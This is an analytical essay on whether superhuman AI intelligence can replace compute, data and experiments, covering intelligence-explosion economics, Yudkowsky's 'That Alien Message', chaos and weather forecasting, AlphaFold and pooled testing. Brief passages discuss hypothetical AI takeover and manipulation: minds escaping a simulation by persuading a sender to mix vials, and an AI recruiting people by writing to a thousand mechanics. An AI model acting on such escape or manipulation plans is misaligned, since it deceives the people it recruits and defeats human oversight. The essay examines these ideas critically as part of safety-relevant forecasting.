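- Lewis Terman's long-running study of children with IQs above 140 found that they did reasonably well in life, but not all of them were highly successful. The study had tested two future Nobel prize winners and rejected them because their scores were too low.
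- The number of researchers has risen for decades while the productivity of each has fallen, by 8 to 10 percent a year across fields.
- Information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s.

The last two pieces of evidence concern something other than the quality of thought. Productivity per researcher fell as more people were added, which resembles adding copies of an AI, and the fall may only mean that the remaining discoveries are harder. Information technology automated only part of the thinking. The evidence on IQ and earnings comes closest to measuring the quality of thought, so whether it carries over to AI matters most.

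The evidence on earnings carries over poorly to Amodei's question about what happens to someone's results when their ability rises. Earnings measure what a person gets paid, and a mathematician may choose a modest salary while producing something of great value. The finding about top earners also gives the average ability of people who became very rich, rather than the effect of ability on results. If luck strongly affects the highest incomes, the richest people won't be the most able, even if every extra point of ability is worth as much as the last.

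The two Nobel laureates Terman's study rejected as children are weaker evidence against large returns to IQ than they seem, because so few people have an IQ above 140. If one child in 200 does, and these children are fifty times as likely as others to win a Nobel prize, about four out of five winners would still come from the children below the cutoff. The study could therefore have missed two laureates even if the returns to IQ were enormous.

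All of this evidence also compares people only with one another, and no person can think at a hundred times normal speed or make a thousand copies of themselves. Differences between people may therefore be no guide to differences between people and a machine. The evidence does show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee success within the human range, where even the most intelligent person has one body, limited time and a need for other people's cooperation. An AI system would also need people's cooperation.

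### AI research and the need for compute

Jones expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and modest gains where experiments are a large share of the work, as in drug development. AI research is hard to place because its product is software, but researchers have to test their ideas in training runs that use a lot of computing power.

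AI research is also the field where the answer has the largest consequences. If AI systems can do AI research, each improvement may help produce the next. Forecasters call a runaway process of this kind a software intelligence explosion if it needs no extra computer chips. The main argument against one is that the compute available for experiments would stay fixed while the amount of thinking grew.

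According to Whitfill and Wu, the strength of this argument depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimental compute. If σ is below 1, even unlimited thinking can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. An explosion would then require each advance to make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, more thinking alone can keep raising research effort. An explosion is then plausible, but still depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

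Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the ratio of compute to staff at four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed with the relative price of compute. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

Measured as raw computing power, compute became much cheaper over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. This gives the higher of the two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, 2.58. Each halving of the relative price of compute came with about six times as much compute per employee, so by this measure thinking and compute are strong substitutes.

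Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, reasoning that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They measured a company's supply of experiments as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. Those models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to an employee, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with employees and that the two are complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions.

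The two estimates come from the same shift in spending, but they differ because experiments became more expensive while calculations became cheaper.

The data can't show which is right. No company published its research compute for the whole period, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it. They multiplied the research group Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by one third for every company and every year, because a news report had put OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute at 1 to 3 in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used only 10 percent. The definitions may differ, but the two figures are hard to reconcile.

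Assuming the wrong ratio distorts the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade, because the regression absorbs a constant error. The frontier-experiments estimate is especially sensitive to such changes. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company has the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is only weak evidence for it.

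The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89, and a value below 1 means that the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. With only the years from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. They nevertheless describe their checks as giving similar results.

The underlying disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If small training runs reliably predict the results of large ones, careful thinkers can learn a lot from a fixed amount of compute, and raw computing power is the right measure. If some ideas work or fail only at full scale, thinking can't replace the large runs. It also matters whether laboratories already have more good ideas than they can test.

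### Measuring the feedback directly

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the earlier findings on σ inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are co-authors, so this is partly a judgement on their own work. The team tries to avoid the problem by asking how much a more capable AI model raises research productivity, without specifying how thinking and compute combine.

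It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. In recent years, research inputs and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level) have both grown about threefold a year, so raising research inputs by a given percentage eventually raises efficiency by about the same percentage. Tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. For the feedback loop between capability and research to sustain an acceleration, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

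The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clearly proven benefit for software engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and crossing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

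This estimate is the closest we have to a measured answer to Amodei's question, but it is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. It also covers only the human part of research, not experiments, so the true value for the period is probably below 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average, and the most recent points may be worth much more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers are finding the help more valuable.

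The feedback could also strengthen for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Once that process costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Some improvements also have low natural limits. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A company might therefore see a burst of progress without starting an explosion.

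In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the standard way of counting research effort. Many models add up researchers as if they were interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

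An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does a few tasks superbly, but people still do the rest and slow progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to exceed 1. A return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research input more than doubles what that kind of progress contributes. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. In simulations that vary the inputs to his calculation over plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

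Tadepalli's estimate for capability starts from measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task, in human working time, AI models can complete with a 50 percent success rate. He then assumes that task lengths in AI research are distributed like those of METR's 96 test tasks. By his figures, each doubling of the task length that models can handle automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. But METR chose its tasks to test AI models, and they may not be representative of a research laboratory's work.

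The model leaves out experiments, which matters more for the dispute over compute. It uses "compute" to mean only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli sets σ between research tasks at 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI, and finds that uncertainty about it hardly affects the outcome. That result can't be used to dismiss the compute bottleneck, because if large experiments are essential, progress could stall for lack of chips to run them on even if both of his conditions hold.

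Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 description of their study. Downloads showed no corresponding increase. If both percentages applied to the same developers, Amdahl's law would imply that coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to approve it. AI could take over much of that as well, which would narrow the gap. Raising downloads through better programming would be harder, because people have only so much use for new software.

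## Thinking instead of observing: how far intelligence replaces data

Amodei counts the need for data among the limits on what intelligence can achieve. The boldest objection is that people waste most of the data they already have, so a much better thinker could learn from old records, or from a glance, what others need years of observation to find. Weather forecasting and biology provide real examples of this. But some observations don't contain the answer to a question, and better thinking can't extract it from them.

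### The case that little data is enough

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one every second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The flickers form a grid of about four million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive, and further grids follow every ten years. Scientists work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and then deduce much of its physics. The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who are running the scientists' world as a simulation. The humans eventually outwit the senders by persuading one to mix vials that arrive by post, much as in the scenario that Kelly quotes.

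Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple."

Yudkowsky accepts that, in theory, one bit of data can on average rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Singling out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones therefore takes about 20 bits, and a single uncompressed webcam picture can contain seven million. He also accepts that repeated bits and bits unrelated to the question add nothing. But he thinks people are so far below the theoretical limit that we can infer little from it about what a superintelligence could do.

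His real-life example is Einstein. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. The excess is about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century. Einstein's theory gave the right figure in 1915. Four years later, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found that gravity bends light as he had predicted. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the wait for the eclipse delayed no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell from Mercury that the theory was right. They think scientists insist on new data mainly to guard against hindsight and cheating.

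This is a good argument when a theory leaves nothing to adjust, and Einstein had no number he could tune to fit Mercury's orbit. But old data had misled even Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, by an unseen planet called Vulcan, and astronomers searched for it for decades without success. Einstein also made a false start in 1911, when he predicted half the correct bending of light. Yudkowsky and Soares say that his theory was tested on new data after eight years, which is right only if one counts from that prediction. The finished theory was tested after three and a half years.

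Einstein worked from very little data, which impresses Yudkowsky and Soares, but astronomers had spent more than a century and a half recording Mercury's position precisely enough to reveal the discrepancy with Newton's theory.

The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Existing data contain far more than people have extracted, including answers that they would otherwise seek through new observations.
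2. A better reasoner can extract more of what the data contain.
3. A better reasoner therefore needs fewer new observations.

This is hard to deny as a general tendency. The dispute is about how often the existing data contain the particular answer someone needs.

### What three frames of an apple leave out

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to the passage about the apple, agreeing that a superintelligence could easily do the mathematics and would learn a great deal from the first few frames. It might work out that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object and that it speeds up as it falls. But further frames soon add very little, because the 2,001st shows nothing about falling that the first 2,000 did not.

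The frames also give no sign that masses attract one another, the central idea of Newton's theory. Two apples in the picture fall side by side without visibly moving closer. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each only about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for the distance is ten times smaller because of a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

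Other explanations fit the frames at least as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's explanation, the viewer would have to suppose that there is an unseen mass some 10^25 times larger than anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate twisting balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The difference between Newton's gravity and Einstein's is even harder to detect. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the apple came from a computer animation whose code contains no general relativity.

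titotal is attacking the premise that existing data contain the answer. The other premise, that better reasoners extract more, survives. An AI could have deduced the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, titotal writes, but not without them.

titotal argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. That is easier to defend, since anyone who lists every fairly short set of equations will eventually include Einstein's. But being on a long list is of little practical use. Nobody could rely on the theory to correct a satellite's clock until other data had moved it to the top.

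A summary on the LessWrong wiki makes the smaller claim that one or two frames would be enough to deduce Galileo's rule that things fall with constant acceleration. Even that claim is too strong, because without further assumptions it takes three positions to calculate an acceleration and a fourth to check that it is constant.

Programs have derived laws of motion from recordings, but with a lot of help. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a LessWrong discussion, considers one such program. Its makers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, and had chosen the situation because such quantities exist there. A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, calls it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agrees that it doesn't support his claim.

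Yudkowsky's own story also illustrates titotal's point. After ten years of thinking about the first grid, a planet of geniuses still has two rival theories. When the stars begin to flicker again, the first two minutes of new data, just 128 bits, are enough to discredit one of the theories.

### Sampling error

Suppose someone wants to know a coin's chance of landing heads to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. If the true chance is near one half, the estimate from n flips has a standard error of √(0.25/n), and about 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The number of flips therefore has to satisfy

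1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.01, which gives n ≈ 9,600

Greater intelligence does not reduce the number of flips needed to estimate a coin's bias. If the flips are independent, the number of heads contains all the information in the record about the bias, and anyone can count heads. Estimating the bias to within a tenth of a percentage point instead of one point takes a hundred times as many flips, or about 960,000.

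Now suppose the coin came from one of two machines. One makes fair coins, and the other makes coins that land heads 60 percent of the time. Someone who knows this can flip the coin about 265 times and conclude that it came from the second machine if more than 55 percent of the flips are heads. The chance of error is about 5 percent whichever machine made the coin. Ruling out every other probability of heads in advance reduces the number of flips needed by more than 9,000.

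Someone clever can reduce the number of flips a little further, to about 130 on average, by reviewing the evidence after every flip and stopping as soon as it is strong enough. The statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no rule with the same error rates needs fewer flips on average. Knowing about the machines saved far more flips, and somebody had to learn about them from earlier observations.

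A reasoner can also look for a different kind of data. One commenter on the essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that a coin toss that is random to a person may be predictable to a robot watching it with a high-speed camera. A few seconds of film might then replace thousands of flips, though the reasoner would still need the camera.

The same arithmetic applies to medicine. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, doctors have to observe about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. A chemist who understood the drug well enough might predict the reaction before any patient took it. But that understanding would have to come from other data, such as measurements on liver cells.

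### Records that fit two explanations

More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Suppose a manufacturer has records of 1,000 pumps and finds that worn bearings and vibration are correlated.

| | Bearing worn | Bearing sound |
|---|---|---|
| Pump vibrates | 400 | 100 |
| Pump runs smoothly | 100 | 400 |

Worn bearings may make pumps vibrate, or vibration may wear out the bearings. Either explanation would produce exactly the numbers in the table. Half of the pumps have worn bearings, and 80 percent of those vibrate, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The percentages are the same if the pumps are grouped by vibration and checked for worn bearings. A million more records would measure these percentages more precisely without favouring either explanation. Statisticians call this a problem of identification.

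An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a mechanic chooses 100 pumps at random and fits them all with unworn bearings. Afterwards, about 20 of these pumps will vibrate if worn bearings cause the vibration, and about 50 will if vibration causes the wear. Good reasoning can reduce the number of such experiments needed.

A good reasoner would first look for other records. Dated inspections might show whether the wear or the vibration came first. A supplier might once have shipped a batch of soft bearings that ended up in pumps more or less at random, creating an accidental experiment. If the records show that those pumps vibrate more than the others, the wear probably causes the vibration. When records cover three or more variables, the pattern of which ones are unrelated can sometimes also reveal the direction of cause. The experts in Yudkowsky's story search for such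 patterns.

These methods all depend on information that the original table lacks, and sometimes that information no longer exists anywhere. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, describes questions for which many different histories would have left the same evidence. A superintelligence could infer more from this evidence than people can, but it couldn't recover the lost information.

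### Chaos and the forecast horizon

For a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a simple formula shows how little a forecaster gains from better measurements. Suppose the error in measuring the starting state is e₀ and it doubles every τ hours. It reaches the largest tolerable error, E, after

T = τ × log₂(E/e₀)

T is the forecast horizon. Measurements a thousand times more precise make e₀ a thousand times smaller but add only τ × log₂(1,000), or about ten doubling times, to the horizon. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson use this logarithmic return to argue that there is a low limit to how well even a mind with unlimited computing power could predict some things.

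A companion essay, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies the idea to a ball bouncing between disks. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a disk. Launching the ball a thousand times more precisely would add only about four predictable bounces. *The Structure of Opacity* recounts a more extreme case: the physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe makes the motion of gas molecules unpredictable after about fifty collisions.

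*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) puts the doubling time of errors in several AI weather models at 33 to 37 hours. At that rate, measurements a thousand times better would extend a forecast by about two weeks, and measurements ten times better by almost five days. Heninger and Johnson put the present limit at about ten days, so a tenfold improvement would extend it to about 15 days, which agrees with a 2019 simulation study cited in Vonich and Hakim (2025), *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*.

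The formula probably overestimates how much forecast time better measurements add, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Each gain in precision therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first halving of the error added one day, the second half a day, the third a quarter and so on, perfect measurements would add only two days in total. Meteorologists call this faster growth of smaller errors the butterfly effect.

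### Forty years of weather records

Weather forecasting also provides some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist known for the butterfly effect, doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past records alone. One estimate was that this would take about 10^30 years of records. AI models have since learned to do it from about 40 years of records, and their forecasts are better on many measures than the best ones based on physics.

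The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day very like today and copy what happened next. The wait for a close match grows exponentially with the number of features that have to agree. If thirty independent features each had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, a match would take about 10^30 attempts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks don't need a match, because they learn a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They can also apply what they learn from events in one region to similar events elsewhere. A better way of extracting information from data thus replaced a vast amount of data. However, the 40 years of records had already been heavily processed, combining observations from all over the world with a physics-based model that fills the gaps.

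Hassanzadeh and colleagues also argue that the models succeed partly because their training data leave out most of the smallest and fastest motions. A model therefore learns the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without inheriting their rapidly growing errors. The team tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks forecast the slow variables about seven times worse when trained on every variable at the finest time step than when trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals.

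The weather model Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its forecasts are skilful for 9.3 days when it advances in 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days when it advances in one-hour steps. Part of the drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds a little error. But in the simplified system, networks trained only on the slow variables kept most of their usual behaviour even at the finest time step, so the number of steps probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

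The same gap in the data explains why these models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. Small errors grow much more slowly in them than in physics-based simulations. This doesn't mean that errors in the real atmosphere grow slowly too. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tests four recent AI models, concludes that future models need better physical constraints. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are less sure that such constraints would improve forecasts, since the missing physics may be what makes large weather systems hard to predict. They argue that no network design can make up for information missing from the training data. AI models also struggle to predict extremes unlike any in that data.

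Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, another AI weather model, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state of each forecast until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. When they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather, some skill lasted until day 33.

But nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts only as proof that such starting states exist. Matching known data is much weaker evidence here than it was for Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, because each starting state contains roughly ten million adjustable numbers and Einstein had none to adjust.

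It is also unclear what the adjustments corrected. A starting state closer to the real atmosphere should help any good model, but when Pangu-Weather started from the same adjusted states, its improvement peaked at only 21 percent, on day four. So many of the adjustments were probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. As with the pumps, the same records fit two explanations, a wrong starting state and a faulty model. To separate them, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 percent to 10 percent. Thought partly replaced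 missing measurements here, although an error that both models had learned from their shared training data could still pass the check.

### Getting by without long forecasts

People rarely need an exact forecast for its own sake, so limits on prediction may not limit action much. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that the argument from chaos applies equally to humans, who achieve a great deal in an unpredictable world.

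One way to cope is to rely on statistics. A farmer can choose a pump using the average rainfall, even though nobody can forecast the rain on a particular day next June. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In more complicated systems, however, the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

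The same distinction applies to predicting people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos in the brain may make it impossible to simulate exactly how someone would respond to a message, which would make people harder to manipulate. Such chaos would rule out plans that depend on one well-chosen remark setting off a long chain of exact consequences. But an AI system that needed one mechanic's help could write to a thousand mechanics without knowing which of them would agree.

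Another way is to correct errors before they grow. A critic commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can replace one another. A fusion reactor holds a chaotic plasma in place with control systems that react very quickly but aren't very clever. An upside-down pendulum stays upright if a motor shakes its pivot fast enough.

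In the pinball example, feedback greatly reduces the precision a player needs. Suppose the ball has to stay within a centimetre of its planned path for 12 bounces. A player who can only aim the launch must control it to within one 240-millionth of a centimetre, while a player who can push the ball back into place after every bounce only needs to know its position to within a fifth of a centimetre.

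This is a strong reply to the claim that chaos makes control impossible, but it does little to support the idea that intelligence can make up for a lack of physical resources. Feedback replaces a long forecast with equipment that has to be in the right place and keep working. The player needs a camera and something that can push the ball, the reactor needs magnets and sensors, and even the shaken pendulum needs a motor. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their interventions daily. An AI system without such equipment could ask people to take readings and make corrections, which would be fast enough for a slowly clogging strainer but far too slow for a plasma.

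Engineers can also avoid the problem by choosing predictable designs. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and then aim for ramps that return it, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. The water inside a pump is turbulent, but the pump's total output is steady enough for the maker to print in the manual. A planner can reject any plan that depends on a long chain of exact events. How much this helps depends on whether there is a predictable route to the goal. Choosing such a route takes intelligence, but the planner usually also needs data, such as the maker's tests of the pump, to know that the route is predictable.

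According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that superior intelligence might bring less of an advantage over long periods if good long-range plans rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are difficult to find, and that chief executives may owe their jobs partly to other qualities, such as charisma. Its conclusion seems only partly right to me. Chaos reduces the gain from extra intelligence but doesn't show that the gain is close to zero, and nobody has measured how large the gain is.

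### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best-known case of a computer program replacing laboratory measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, but measuring the shape can take months or years. It usually means growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, or imaging frozen molecules with an electron microscope. Experiments in the 1960s suggested that the sequence of many proteins determines their shape, but for decades nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the sequence.

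In 2020 AlphaFold 2, made by Google's AI company DeepMind, came close to matching laboratory measurements of protein shapes in a blind contest. The organisers chose proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was nearly three. DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists can now often start work with a predicted shape instead of having to measure it first.

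AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, not from the laws of physics alone. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Its managers have estimated that repeating a typical measurement would cost about $100,000. At that price, recreating AlphaFold's training data would cost around $17 billion.

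AlphaFold also draws on large collections of protein sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other across related species. The sequences therefore contain clues about shape, even though many biologists collected them for other purposes. This supports the premise that old data contain answers nobody has yet extracted. But AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, because they provide too few clues.

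Even where AlphaFold works well, biologists have to measure a lot. Many proteins switch between several shapes, and a standard prediction shows only one. Others have no fixed shape. Changing a single amino acid can stop a protein from folding properly, yet AlphaFold 2 often predicts almost the same shape as for the original protein. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules, but it was also trained on measured examples. Both versions estimate how reliable each part of a prediction is, which helps biologists decide what to measure next. Even confident predictions are sometimes wrong in details that matter for designing a drug.

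Knowing a protein's shape also leaves most medical questions open. A drug's effect depends on feedback throughout the body. *The Structure of Opacity* argues that researchers often can't deduce that effect even from complete knowledge of the molecules, so they have to run a trial. A chemist can design a drug around a predicted shape in an afternoon, but a trial may still need 3,000 patients to reveal a reaction that affects one in a thousand.

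## Thinking instead of testing: how far intelligence replaces experiments

When existing data don't contain the answer, someone has to run an experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting for results would slow down even minds that think thousands of times faster than people. But in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they list six ways to wait less:

- find the answer in old results
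- find a faster test that is about as reliable
- run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel
- combine many tests into one and untangle the results afterwards
- build devices that run experiments faster
- build something that works whichever hypothesis is true

The money and time that testing takes depend on the number of tests, the number of rounds and the duration of each test. A new round begins whenever someone has to see the last results before choosing the next tests. The cost of equipment and staff grows mainly with the number of tests. The total time is roughly the number of rounds times the duration of a test, provided there is enough equipment to run a whole round at once.

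### One faulty item among 1,024

Suppose a water company has a sample from each of 1,024 pumps and knows that exactly one sample is contaminated. A laboratory test takes a day and shows only whether a tube contains any contaminated water.

Testing the samples one at a time takes up to 1,023 tests, but the laboratory can find the contaminated sample with ten tests by repeatedly halving the group. It first mixes a drop from each of 512 samples and tests the mixture, which shows which half contains the contaminated sample. It then tests a mixture of half of the samples that could still be contaminated, and so on. The ten tests take ten days, because each mixture depends on the previous result.

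A better design needs only one day. The laboratory numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number with ten binary digits. It then prepares ten tubes, one for each digit position, and puts a drop of each sample into the tubes for the positions where its number has a 1. Sample 5 is 0000000101, so it goes into the eighth and tenth tubes. If only those two tubes test positive, sample 5 is the contaminated one.

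| Method | Tests | Rounds | Drops to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | up to 1,023 | up to 1,023 | up to 1,023 |
| Each separately, all at once | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| Repeated halving | 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Ten mixtures at once | 10 | 1 | 5,120 |

No amount of intelligence can reliably find the sample in fewer than ten tests. Nine yes-or-no tests have only 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers, so with 1,024 samples at least two would share the same set. Intelligence also can't shorten the day the laboratory has to wait for the result.

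A laboratory with 1,023 test kits can finish in a day without any clever design. With a well-designed procedure, it needs only 10 kits but has to do about five times as much pipetting.

The minimum of ten tests depends on what people already know and on how many results each test can have. If repair records narrow the search to 32 pumps, five tests are enough. An instrument with more than two possible readings also reduces the number of tests. Finding one heavy ball among 1,024 with a balance takes seven weighings, because a balance can tip left, tip right or stay level, and 3^7 is 2,187. Both reductions depend on data or equipment that somebody had to provide.

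Combining tests also makes mistakes harder to notice. If samples 3 and 4 are both contaminated, the last three tubes test positive, exactly as they would if sample 7 were the only bad one. A contaminated drop among 512 may also be too dilute to detect. And if each test has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent. Repeating every test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 93 percent but takes 30 tests. Another design adds four mixtures to the original ten, chosen so that the laboratory can correct any single wrong result. With these 14 tests, it identifies the right sample about 85 percent of the time.

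### Many weak tests

Unreliable tests can together give a reliable answer if their errors are independent. If a quick test is right 70 percent of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98 percent of the time. A laboratory with 25 sets of equipment can run all 25 at once.

The calculation fails if the tests share a flaw. If all 25 use the same kind of liver cell, and a drug affects those cells differently than it affects a living liver, the tests will all give the same wrong answer. If there is a 10 percent chance of a mismatch that reverses the result, no number of repeats can make the answer more than 90 percent reliable.

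A chemistry project in October 2026 had a shared flaw of this kind. Google and the company Molecule.one combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, Molecule.one's AI platform Maria and a robot laboratory to look for a new reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, Maria set the conditions for 384 experiments, and chemists adjusted the plan. Two ingredients in nearly all the experiments turned out to be incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen.

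One experiment without the troublesome ingredient worked. The chemists and the AI replaced that ingredient and changed other conditions. After that, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and in the final round, six of seven succeeded.

The 384 experiments therefore provided far less information than 384 independent tests would have. A pilot with a handful of them might have exposed the problem using much less material, but it would have added a round. Running all the experiments at once saves time if the plan is sound, but risks wasting materials on a flawed one.

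Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the project took 31 days from idea to validated reaction. The AI came up with the idea within three days, so even an instant idea would have left four weeks of work. That is still fast for a new reaction. A better chemist than either Gemini or the people involved might have spotted the incompatibility and avoided a round of experiments.

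### Faster tests and faster instruments

A faster test often measures something other than what people want to know. For example, researchers may measure blood pressure for a few weeks instead of counting heart attacks for years. They need earlier data showing that the quick measurement predicts the slow one, and the prediction can fail when someone intervenes.

In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial, patients taking either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. A clever doctor might have suspected this, but could not have established it from the records of irregular heartbeats alone.

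Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example of a faster test. A civilisation with spaceflight could have tested general relativity in less than a day by checking clocks on satellites, instead of waiting for an eclipse. This would work because a clock on a navigation satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, which atomic clocks can easily detect. Nobody had a satellite or an atomic clock in 1915, though. The faster test saves a few years of waiting but requires an enormous amount of equipment, which took decades to develop.

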